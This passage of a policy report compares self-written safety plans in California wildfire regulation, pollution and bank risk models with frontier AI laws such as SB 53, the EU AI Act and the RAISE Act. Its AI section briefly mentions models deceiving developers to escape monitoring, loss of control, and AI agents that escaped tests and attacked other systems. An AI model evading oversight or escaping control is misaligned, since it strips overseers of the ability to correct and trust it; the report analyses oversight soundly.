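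Regulators had considered this hazard before. In 2001 they proposed that utilities remove unused lines unless they could prove a future use for them. After lobbying by Edison and others, the commission adopted a weaker rule in 2005 that let the lines stay until company executives decided they were "permanently abandoned", according to KFI AM 640's *Utilities' Lobbying Blamed for Keeping Old Power Lines* (2025). Michael Peevey, a former commission president, later said that with today's knowledge "perhaps we would have come to a different conclusion", as quoted by Claremont McKenna College.

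Southern California Edison's *An Idle Line is Idle* replies that the rulemaking followed the normal procedure, with workshops, written comments and a vote by the full commission. It adds that there are legitimate reasons to keep idle lines, and that removing them can be complicated and unsafe. The procedure may well have been normal, but it produced a rule that let a line's owner decide when it applied, much as the commission later let PG&E decide whether it needed a fire plan.

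The Kincade Fire started on a PG&E line that had once served a power plant closed in 2001. PG&E no longer needed the line, but it was still connected to the grid, so induction played no part. The commission fined PG&E $40 million for failing to remove the line, among other violations, and PG&E agreed to take down 72 abandoned lines. *Useless high-voltage power lines risk sparking California fires* (Chediak and Merrill, 2025) reports that PG&E had removed 64 of them by the end of 2024.

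But the agreement covered only PG&E. In February 2025 the commission told state lawmakers that it had no comprehensive list or map of idle lines and did not require utilities to report them. Edison declined to tell Chediak and Merrill how many miles of idle line it had. Without a full list, a regulator can't tell which utilities to ask why they haven't followed PG&E's example.

Edison's plan gave the regulator little reason to ask about transmission lines. In the 2023 version, Edison wrote that these lines "generally have a lower risk of ignition" than the smaller wires that serve neighbourhoods, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EDISON NEGLECTED AGING LINES*. This may be true of the average line, and Edison spent heavily on the smaller wires, but it fell behind on the transmission work and inspections it had told regulators it would do. Energy Safety approved the latest version of the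 plan shortly before the fire, and the commission ratified it days after.

A December 2025 order finally dealt with 355 miles of Edison's idle lines. Edison said the industry had no common practice for grounding such lines. If so, comparing grounding methods would not have given Edison a practice to copy. But utilities differed on whether to keep idle lines at all, and regulators had known this since PG&E's agreement.

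Edison also says it had never seen an idle, disconnected transmission line start a fire. The victims' lawyers point to a company training video about a line that Edison had switched off for repairs in 2007. The line became live again while lying on the ground and started several fires. Edison says that case was different. Even so, the video shows that the company knew about induction, and a company can train staff about a hazard for years without addressing it in its wildfire plan.

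Removing the lines would have been affordable. PG&E estimated that taking down about 260 miles would cost up to $268 million, or about $1 million a mile. At that rate, 355 miles would cost about $370 million. Assuming, for illustration, that a fire like Eaton costs $10 billion, removal would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of one such fire by 3.7 percentage points. Grounding the lines properly would have been even cheaper. Nobody knew before 2025 how likely such a fire was, but a regulator could have asked Edison to do this calculation.

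### The 2025 reform law

California passed Senate Bill 254 in September 2025, while the cause of the Eaton fire was still under investigation. The law moved wildfire plans to a four-year cycle and tied them more closely to the commission's decisions on electricity rates. Those decisions also run on a four-year cycle, so a utility's safety promises and its budget can now cover the same period.

Reviewing safety and cost separately had caused practical problems. In 2023 PG&E wanted to bury many more miles of line, but its work slowed while it waited to hear how much of that year's spending it could recover from customers. Utilities also earn a regulated profit on capital projects such as burying lines, but not on trimming trees. An Edison study found that covering bare wires reduced wildfire risk about four times as much per dollar as burying them. An agency may approve burying, the more expensive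 option, if it considers only safety, or refuse both options if it considers only cost.

A longer cycle gives officials more time to check the work, but it could also delay a full review of a new hazard. Amendments can partly make up for that delay. Edison amended its plan in June 2026, four months after Energy Safety approved it.

The law did not settle who should pay for fires. The commission's report on wildfire costs, summarised in Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From The California Public Utilities Commission SB 254 Wildfire Report*, describes how strict liability has added to the utilities' financial difficulties. By November 2026 the large utilities were lobbying for a permanent cap on what their shareholders pay, even after a fire caused by the utility's negligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Utilities lobby for shield from wildfire costs* (2026). They argue that wildfire risk has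 damaged their credit ratings, which makes borrowing more expensive and raises customers' bills. Jamie Court of the campaign group Consumer Watchdog replies that utilities will take prevention less seriously if customers pay most of the cost.

### What approval is worth, in California and elsewhere

In California, approval of a plan mainly affects who ultimately pays, through a safety certificate that carries a presumption that the utility acted reasonably. The state fund may therefore cover most of the Eaton claims unless other parties produce enough evidence against Edison. Los Angeles County prosecutors are considering criminal charges against the company. According to Edison's annual report, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *County prosecutors probing whether Edison should be criminally charged for Eaton fire* (2026), the company could not recover any fines from the fund or customers.

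Other western states have copied the idea of a plan but attached different benefits to it. Utah has required wildfire plans since 2020. Its Public Service Commission approves them, and a utility can recover from its customers the reasonable cost of carrying out its plan. Idaho and Montana went further in 2025. In both states, a utility that has followed its approved plan is presumed not to have been negligent, and a claimant has to overcome that presumption.

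That protection can matter more to victims than California's does, because it affects whether the utility has to compensate them at all. It also makes a poor review more harmful. If a plan omits idle lines and a regulator approves it, the utility could follow the plan, cause a fire with an idle line, and cite the approval in its defence.

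## Statistical studies of plans, self-assessment and results

Audits and case histories show what PG&E did and when, but not how many fires its work prevented. *Dynamic Grid Management Technologies Reduce Wildfire Adaptation Costs* (Warner, Callaway and Fowlie, 2025) estimates that number using records from 2015 to 2023 for 25,000 miles of the company's high-risk lines.

PG&E had tried several measures on these lines. Its enhanced tree work cleared all vegetation within 12 feet of a line, where the law required four. The company buried some lines and shut others off in the most dangerous weather. In 2021 it began using "fast-trip settings", which make circuit breakers more sensitive on dangerous days, so that a line loses power almost as soon as a branch touches it.

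### Comparing equally dangerous circuits

Comparing circuits that received a lot of enhanced tree work with those that received little or none would give a misleading estimate of its effect, because the first group was already more likely to start fires. Before any of PG&E's new measures, a circuit in that group had about a 0.1% chance of starting a vegetation fire on an average day, against 0.03% for a circuit in the second group. Even if the work had halved the risk, the treated circuits would still have started more fires than the others, and the work would have looked harmful.

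Warner and colleagues therefore built their own model to predict each circuit's daily risk from weather, terrain and the circuit's features. They trained it on fires from 2015 to 2019, before most of PG&E's new programmes were under way. PG&E had done enhanced work on at least half the length of 87 circuits. The researchers tried to match each of these with two circuits that had almost the same predicted risk but enhanced work on less than a tenth of their length, and found matches for 84.

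The comparison was possible only because PG&E had not started with its riskiest circuits, as the federal monitor had found. The treated circuits were riskier on average, partly because they were more than twice as long, but PG&E had left enough equally risky circuits untreated to compare them with. A utility that always treated the riskiest circuits first would make its work much harder to evaluate. But if a utility can treat only half of a group of equally risky circuits this year, it could choose them by lottery, which would give regulators a comparison without making anyone less safe.

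Warner and colleagues evaluated the breaker settings by comparing fires before and after the change, because by 2022 PG&E was using the settings on every circuit in its high-threat areas. They counted only days dangerous enough for PG&E to turn the settings on, or days in earlier years when it would have done so. This is weaker evidence than the matched circuits provide, since any difference might be partly due to other improvements at PG&E in those years. The later days were also slightly damper, although their overall predicted risk was nearly the same.

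| Measure | Cut in vegetation fires on high-risk days | 95% confidence interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive breaker settings | 82% | 67% to 90% | Before and after |
| Enhanced tree work on at least half the circuit | 48% | 3% to 73% | Matched circuits |
| Burying lines | 100% | None | Assumption |
| Shutting off power | 100% | None | Assumption |

The interval for tree work is so wide that the work may have done almost nothing or nearly as much as the breaker settings. Where PG&E had treated only 10% to 50% of a circuit, there was no clear effect on high-risk days. The intervals also leave out any error in the risk model.

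Warner and colleagues estimate that there would have been 4.5 times as many vegetation fires in 2022 and 2023 without these measures. About 80% of the reduction came from the breaker settings.

### The cheapest measure

The breaker settings cost PG&E about $150 million in 2022, mostly because crews have to patrol a line before turning it back on. They also caused about six million customer-hours of blackouts. Warner and colleagues value lost power at an average of roughly $10 per customer-hour, which puts the cost to customers at another $60 million.

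The breaker settings' total annual cost of $210 million would bury only 70 miles of line at $3 million a mile. Buried lines last for decades, so a comparison over 40 years is fairer. Ignoring interest, the settings would cost $8.4 billion over that period, enough to bury 2,800 of the 25,000 miles they protect.

PG&E plans to bury 10,000 miles of power lines, which could cost its customers up to $60 billion. Warner and colleagues estimate that if PG&E buried its riskiest lines and used neither shutoffs nor the new settings, fires from the remaining lines would destroy about 4,500 buildings over 40 years. With shutoffs and the new settings, PG&E could reduce the risk to the same level while burying few or no lines, and save about $30 billion.

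There are still reasons to bury lines. The breaker settings leave about 18% of the ignition risk, and a utility may want to eliminate that risk on its worst lines. Burying also costs less per building saved than enhanced tree work, despite the enormous initial expense, because trees grow back. But once the settings are in use, burying costs about four times as much per building saved as it would without them.

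These results support letting firms write their own plans. PG&E tried the settings on about half of its high-threat area in 2021 and extended them to the rest a year later. A detailed rule written in 2019 would probably have required the methods experts already favoured, such as clearing trees and covering or burying wires. It might also have committed money and crews that PG&E could put to better use.

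### Why a utility may prefer to bury lines

A utility that can choose its own methods won't necessarily choose the cheapest. Regulators let PG&E earn a return on the cost of burying lines, but not on the cost of patrols or tree work. Customers pay both the cost and the return over the life of the line. If burying a mile costs $3 million, customers repay this evenly over 40 years, and the company earns 7.5% a year on the unpaid balance, customers pay about $4.5 million in returns on top of the $3 million.

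Most of that $4.5 million may be what lenders and shareholders require. The utility has a reason to overinvest only if regulators allow it more than investors require. Warner and colleagues cite research suggesting that regulators often do, by 1 to 5 percentage points on shareholders' money. If shareholders supplied half the money for the mile and the excess was 2 points, they would gain about $600,000 over the 40 years, or $6 billion for 10,000 miles.

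Liability also gives a utility reason to favour burying its lines, the measure that comes closest to eliminating fires, even at a very high price. The utility may have to pay for a fire that a line starts, while its customers pay to bury the line.

This does not prove that PG&E planned to bury 10,000 miles of power lines for profit, and the company also adopted the cheap settings. But an official who checks only whether a plan would reduce fires will not notice if another plan would do so for much less money. The official needs estimates of what each measure costs and prevents, preferably from someone who doesn't profit from the choice. Warner and colleagues show that outsiders can produce such estimates from public data.

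### The lines outside the study

Warner and colleagues studied only fires started by vegetation touching distribution lines, the smaller wires that serve neighbourhoods. This was reasonable because 95% of the ignitions PG&E recorded were on distribution lines, and vegetation contact in high-threat areas accounted for 98% of the acreage burned by fires from those lines.

The Camp Fire accounted for two-thirds of the buildings destroyed by fires from PG&E's equipment in the study period. It started on transmission equipment, as the Kincade and Eaton fires did. A utility could therefore prevent most of its ignitions and still be exposed to its worst losses.

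The damage estimates are also less certain than the ignition estimates, because only about 0.5% of the fires burned more than 10,000 acres. The cost comparisons include burned buildings but not deaths or smoke.

### Whether planning laws reduce pollution

The PG&E results show which safety measures worked, but not whether the duty to write a plan made any difference, since every large electric utility in California has that duty. To find out, researchers need to compare similar firms with and without it.

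Some American states passed planning laws for toxic chemicals like the one in Massachusetts. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) compared manufacturing plants in 14 states with such laws to plants in the rest of the country, using data on about 31,000 plants over several years.

The comparison is between changes in pollution, not levels. In a made-up example, plants in states with planning laws cut their releases from 100 tonnes to 70, while plants elsewhere cut theirs from 100 to 85. The 15-tonne cut elsewhere represents the national trend, so the estimated effect of the planning laws is the additional 15 tonnes cut in states that have them. This estimate is wrong if those states also passed other environmental rules at about the same time.

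Bennear found that plants under planning laws reduced their toxic releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to report changing their processes to reduce the amount of toxic waste they produced. This is some of the best evidence that a duty to plan can improve results even when the government doesn't prescribe them.

The main weakness is that plants report their own releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a national database. Careless reporting would not bias the comparison much if it were equally common in every state, but a planning law could change how a plant reports as well as how much it pollutes. A plant that measures its chemicals carefully for the first time may discover releases it had missed, which would make the law look less effective than it is. Plants may also choose the estimation method that shows the best results, so that their plans look successful.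 *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later paper from Brandeis University, similarly argues that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports.

Reporting thresholds cause another problem, because a plant only has to report a chemical if it handles more than a certain amount. If the threshold is 10,000 pounds and a plant goes from using 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting that chemical. Its releases then seem to fall to zero, although its operations have barely changed. Bennear examined this problem in Massachusetts in an earlier paper, published under the name Lori Snyder in conference proceedings partly funded by the EPA.

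### Which firms keep their promises

An average improvement can hide large differences between firms. Jodi Short, a law professor, and Michael Toffel of Harvard Business School studied a programme in which plants promised the Environmental Protection Agency to police themselves. According to Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime*, these plants later had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less.

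But Short and Toffel found strong evidence of both effects only among plants with clean compliance records. A plant's promise to self-police was therefore a useful signal, but apparently only if the plant had a clean record.

The plants in this programme volunteered, and some may have been about to improve anyway. A law that requires every firm to write a plan also covers firms that would never have volunteered, so its average effect could be smaller.

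The result is relevant to the dispute over whether a California utility should lose its safety certificate because of past failures. Chemical plants differ from electric utilities, but Short and Toffel's evidence suggests that a firm's record is one of the better guides to how far its next promise can be trusted. A regulator that ignores the record has to rely more on how well the plan is written.

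### What banks reported about their own risks

Banking provides a more direct test of self-assessment because banks quantify their risks and the outcomes soon follow. Since 2007, German banks have been able to use their own risk models to help set their capital requirements. The most important number is the estimated chance that a borrower will default within a year. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs.

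*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) examined business loans by the 45 German banks that adopted the model-based approach. For loans where the banks' own estimates determined capital requirements, the banks put the average chance of default at 1.8%. These borrowers' actual default rate was between 2.1% and 3.0% in every year from 2008 to 2012.

The same banks were much less optimistic about loans whose capital requirement did not yet depend on their risk estimates. For those loans, the average estimate was 2.6%, and actual defaults ranged from 1.9% to 2.6%. This suggests that Germany's recession in this period does not alone explain why the banks underestimated defaults on the other loans.

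#### How researchers could measure the gap

Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans under the new system and others under the old one. A company that borrowed from two banks could therefore be under the new system at one and the old system at the other. Both banks were estimating the company's chance of default, which does not depend on the particular loan. For the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22% to 29% lower under the new system, where it affected the bank's capital.

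The banks also charged more interest on the loans that they had reported as safer, an average of 8.8% on the loans under the new system compared with 7.9% on the others. As Behn and colleagues argue, this suggests that the banks knew the loans were risky. The interest rates come from a much smaller sample than the default figures, but the gap also appears when the researchers compare loans made to the same company.

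The underreporting was greatest where it saved the most capital. Under the formula that turns risk estimates into capital requirements, a small reduction in the estimate lowers the requirement most when the estimate is already low. The table divides the loans under the new system into four equal groups.

| Reported chance of default | Actual defaults compared with reported risk | Capital required per €100, using reported risk | Capital required per €100, using actual defaults |
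|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 times | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 times | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 times | €6.70 | €9.40 |
| Above 1.1% | 1.2 times | €13.50 | €14.30 |

These amounts are for the part of each loan not covered by collateral. Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76% more, if the requirement had used actual default rates. Banks with less capital to spare also reported lower risks for the same borrower.

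#### What approval missed

Supervisors approved a model only after the bank had shown that it had used the model internally for at least three years and that the model was suitable for measuring risk. The approved models were slightly better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default, but they underestimated the overall level of risk.

The gap was larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. The banks did not lower their existing estimates when a portfolio moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks had less reason to include unfavourable information that is hard to verify, such as doubts about a company's managers. They say their paper is not about fraud or outright manipulation.

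This limits what any regulator can learn by approving a method in advance. The supervisors had tested the models on data from a time when a low estimate did not save the bank any capital. Once low estimates did save capital, the models became less reliable. A utility's risk model could have the same problem if regulators started using its scores to set budgets or penalties, so regulators would need to keep checking the model against results after approving it.

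#### Comparing banks with each other

American regulators collect similar estimates from large banks that share the same loans. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates for thousands of these loans between 2010 and 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25% below the median for the same loan, while another's were 69% above it.

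Banks with less capital tended to report lower risks, and the pattern was stronger for larger loans and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. The pattern remained when Plosser and Santos looked at how each bank's estimates changed as its own capital changed. This makes it less likely that the pattern arose because banks with a more relaxed attitude to risk both hold little capital and report low risks. The estimates of banks with little capital also did less to explain the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that the estimates left out information the banks used to set those rates.

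Like any comparison between peers, this one cannot reveal an error that all the banks share. Plosser and Santos warn that formal comparisons could also lead banks to report what they expect other banks to report. The estimates would then agree more closely without being more accurate. Benchmarking utilities' plans, or AI developers' assessments of their own models, could go wrong in the same way.

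In their 2025 review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig favour simpler requirements such as leverage ratios, which set a bank's required capital as a share of its total assets, however risky they are. A bank can't lower that requirement by adjusting its risk estimates. But it has to hold as much capital for a safe loan as for a risky one, which encourages it to make risky loans. Regulators introduced model-based requirements largely to solve that problem.

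### Outcomes that firms did not control

All of these researchers needed records of outcomes that did not come entirely from firms' plans. They could not have measured how well PG&E's tree work prevented fires without data on fires, or found that the banks' estimates were too low without data on defaults.

Many of these records exist because governments required them. The fire data in the PG&E study begin in 2015, the year after the utilities commission ordered utilities to report every fire. Some of the data on blackouts caused by the breaker settings came from PG&E's answers to questions that Joseph Mitchell's group asked during reviews of its wildfire plans. As well as informing the decision to approve a plan, the reviews gave outsiders a chance to obtain data that PG&E had not chosen to include.

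PG&E still supplies much of the fire data. If it recorded only 80% of small fires both before and after it changed its breaker settings, the estimated percentage reduction would stay the same. If it recorded a smaller share of them after the change, the estimate would overstate the benefit of the new settings. Large fires are much harder to leave out, because fire departments respond to them and neighbours see them.

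German banks also reported their own loans, but to a central bank register that combined reports from many lenders. If one bank understated a company's risk, another could still report a higher estimate for the same company. Defaults were also common enough to test the estimates. The new system covered about 238,000 yearly loan records with a default rate of at least 2.1%, which means around 5,000 defaults or more. PG&E's most destructive fires are far too few for a similar test.

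Warner and colleagues partly avoided this problem by studying small vegetation fires, which are common. But a hazard may not have caused any earlier fires, as Edison says was true of its idle lines before the Eaton fire. If Edison is right, even a perfect record of its past fires would not have revealed that danger.

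## What AI laws let regulators see, check and refuse

Laws on frontier AI rely mostly on what developers write about themselves. They differ mainly in how much officials can see beyond a developer's written safety framework and what they can do about a bad one.

Four texts cover most of the leading developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act has a voluntary guide to compliance, the Code of Practice. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary agreement that six companies signed in September 2026 ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI).

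| Question | SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code | RAISE Act | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the framework? | Developer | Developer | Developer | Each company sets its own controls |
| Who receives it? | The public | The EU's AI Office | The public and a state office | No authority named |
| What else do officials see? | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | A report on each model; documents they request; their own tests | Incident reports; possibly more under future rules | Nothing specified |
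| Can officials refuse it? | No | Not in advance, but they can order changes or restrict the model | No, but they can write rules | No |
| Is there an outside assessment? | Optional | Expected, with exceptions | Optional | Yes, by an auditor the company hires |
| How soon must developers report incidents? | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 days for the worst disruption of infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches | 72 hours | No deadline |
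| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

None of these texts lets officials reject an AI framework before a developer starts using it, as Energy Safety can with a wildfire plan.

### Following a plan the developer chose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Smaller developers that pass the computing threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but they don't need a framework.

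A framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerously capable, what it does about such a model, how it protects its models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each subject. The law sets no danger threshold and requires no particular test or safeguard.

The developer must then follow its framework and describe its compliance truthfully. Suppose Developer A promises to test every model's hacking ability and delay the release of any that scores above a set level, while Developer B promises only to "consider" hacking risks before each release. If both briefly discuss the risks, run no tests and release a dangerous model, A has broken the law and B probably hasn't. Stricter promises carry more legal risk, which gives developers a reason to promise less than they can do, as Edison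 did with its low wildfire targets. Publication gives them some reason to promise more, because customers, employees and rivals can read a weak framework.

A developer can also change its promises. It must review its framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Outsiders can therefore see when a developer weakens its framework, but the state can't stop the change.

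The ban on false or misleading statements does not cover statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. A developer that hasn't looked very hard for a danger may therefore be able to say honestly that it knows of none. But when a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators took part, including if it used none.

### What the state of California sees

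Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do so every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. The law gives the office no right to see the underlying results, test a model or visit a laboratory.

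Developers may also black out parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to sue.

That reason might come from an employee. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they tell the attorney general about a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company. Under the law, employee reports are the main way the state can get evidence that a developer didn't select. But the protection covers only some employees, and they have to know about the problem and be willing to report it.

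Incident reports cover a narrow range of events. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, and the same is true of losing control of a model. Deception by a model to escape its developer's monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

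SB 53 therefore leaves out most of the AI equivalents of the small fires that California's utilities must report. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The public will also learn less from AI incidents than from fires. The Office of Emergency Services must publish a report every year from 2027, but the report will anonymise and combine the incidents, so readers won't be able to compare developers.

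Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005% for one that takes in $20 billion. Fines for several violations could add up, and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity, but the fine alone would rarely justify delaying an important model.

### The audits California removed

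An earlier version of the bill, from July 2025, would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers were complying with their own safety protocols, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. The audits would have begun only in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The law that Newsom signed that September doesn't require them. It also doesn't require developers to be able to shut down their models, as a tougher bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have.

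Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, though its argument follows from what officials can see. They can easily notice that a framework is missing or omits a subject, but are much less likely to notice that a developer ran a promised test badly.

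In 2026 California left SB 53's main duties unchanged and began to regulate auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September. From 2029, under AB 1405, only registered auditors may check compliance with the state's AI laws. They may not review their own earlier work or have interests that could impair their objectivity. They may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

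The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary state credential for "independent verification organisations". Newsom has ordered officials to publish the credential's criteria by 1 May 2027 and set up the register of auditors by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The main legal incentive to do so is that, in a lawsuit over harm from a model, an audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This is a much smaller benefit than a utility gets from a safety certificate, so developers have less reason to seek an audit. However, a lenient audit would also do less harm to people seeking compensation.

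Even a rigorous audit may not produce a common standard. Audit reports under AB 1405 must describe whether the company followed its internal safety standards. In the example above, an auditor could correctly fail Developer A and pass Developer B, even though B had promised much less.

### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks of large-scale harm. They can comply by following the safety chapter of the Code of Practice. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories send the AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before putting it on the market. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, but signatories don't have to wait for its approval.

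The Code also calls on signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test their models. It makes exceptions for models that are at least as safe as one already assessed, and for developers that have searched for suitable evaluators and found none. The second exception could matter a good deal while qualified evaluators are so scarce.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office can first require a developer to hand over documents and other information. If that isn't enough, it can evaluate the model, order the developer to correct problems and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. A developer with a turnover of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

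The same maximum fine applies to a developer that ignores a request or gives an incomplete or misleading answer. This makes selective disclosure riskier than under SB 53, where nobody has a general right to ask for more information. But the AI Office still has to know what to ask. Its first requests, in late August, included questions about outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release.

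The Commission also has sources besides the developers. It has opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build products on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Those companies may notice faults that the developer hasn't reported. A panel of 60 independent AI experts supports enforcement, giving the AI Office the kind of technical help that California's utilities commission long lacked.

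Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Act binds them all, but a developer may show that it complies without following the Code. Officials may then find it harder to compare that developer's documents with its rivals'.

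These are strong powers on paper. The most important difference from SB 53 is that the AI Office can test a model itself instead of relying on the developer's account of its own tests. But it usually has to act after release, when customers may already depend on the model and the Commission may be more reluctant to restrict it.

### New York's power to write rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Her memorandum said the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the law closer to SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, and developers must report critical safety incidents.

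New York's final AI safety law dropped some of the bill's original checks. At one stage, the bill required a third party to review each developer's safety plan. It would also have let the attorney general read the full plan while the public saw a redacted one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

New York went further than California by creating a supervisor. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers, will oversee developers and can write rules. It could, for example, require developers to report test results in a common format, if its authority extends that far. California's Office of Emergency Services can adopt regulations under SB 53 only to accept a federal incident-reporting scheme in place of its own.

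The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. These amounts are small for the largest developers, so the law's effect will depend largely on how the new office uses its power to write rules.

### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the Accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each promised four layers of oversight: controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Trump called the one-page agreement "morally binding", but no one can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended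 the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

In early December the signatories agreed to a timetable (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the board committee's first meeting to review compliance. The timetable sets no deadline for the auditor's findings, so a company could hire an auditor on time and wait years for a report.

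The Accord, though voluntary, is the only one of the four texts that calls for an outside auditor without exceptions. But each company chooses its own auditor, and there is no common method of testing. The auditor reports to the board committee, so the government may learn only that an audit took place. Each company also sets its own "minimum internal standards", so these may differ between companies.

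### Who writes the outside standards

SB 53 could bring common standards into developers' frameworks because it requires developers to describe how they incorporate "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't define these terms or say which standards a developer must use. The most obvious sources of national and international standards are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the International Organization for Standardization, both of which AB 1405 mentions in its rules for auditors.

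An "industry consensus" would presumably come from the developers themselves. If none of them tests for a particular danger, a developer can leave it out and still follow every consensus practice, much as California's utilities overlooked idle power lines.

California's Legislature found in SB 53 that developers' voluntary reporting was inconsistent and that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The law makes reporting mandatory but lets each developer choose most of the measures it reports.

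The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead work on the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), according to the experts' statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. They finished the chapter in about nine months. It is more specific than SB 53 but leaves developers to set many thresholds themselves. The Code calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge" and encourages developers to improve on current practice.

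Under the Accord, the companies themselves are to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. If those standards later become law, the six signatories will have had a large say in the rules for everyone else, including smaller rivals that did not take part. An expert panel convened by Newsom recommended in November 2026 that the state, "not companies themselves", instead set baseline standards that every AI company must follow, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

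### Proposals for outside verification

The phrase "trust but verify" comes up often in this debate. It was the motto of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned and which influenced SB 53. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a long guide to putting the idea into practice.

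Singer and colleagues write that governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. SB 53 is meant to help by producing evidence for later laws. In their account, the state trusts developers to design their own safeguards, while public bodies verify what the developers report. They want California to build its capacity to evaluate AI, get enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

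Their description of SB 53 is generous, because the law gives public bodies plenty to read but very few ways to verify it. The recommendation to strengthen evaluation is therefore closer to adding the missing half of the law than to improving a part that already works.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. Labels like these would help regulators, because "independently audited" can currently mean almost anything. The paper finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features standard in more established industries, such as extensive use of a company's non-public information.

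#### Cost

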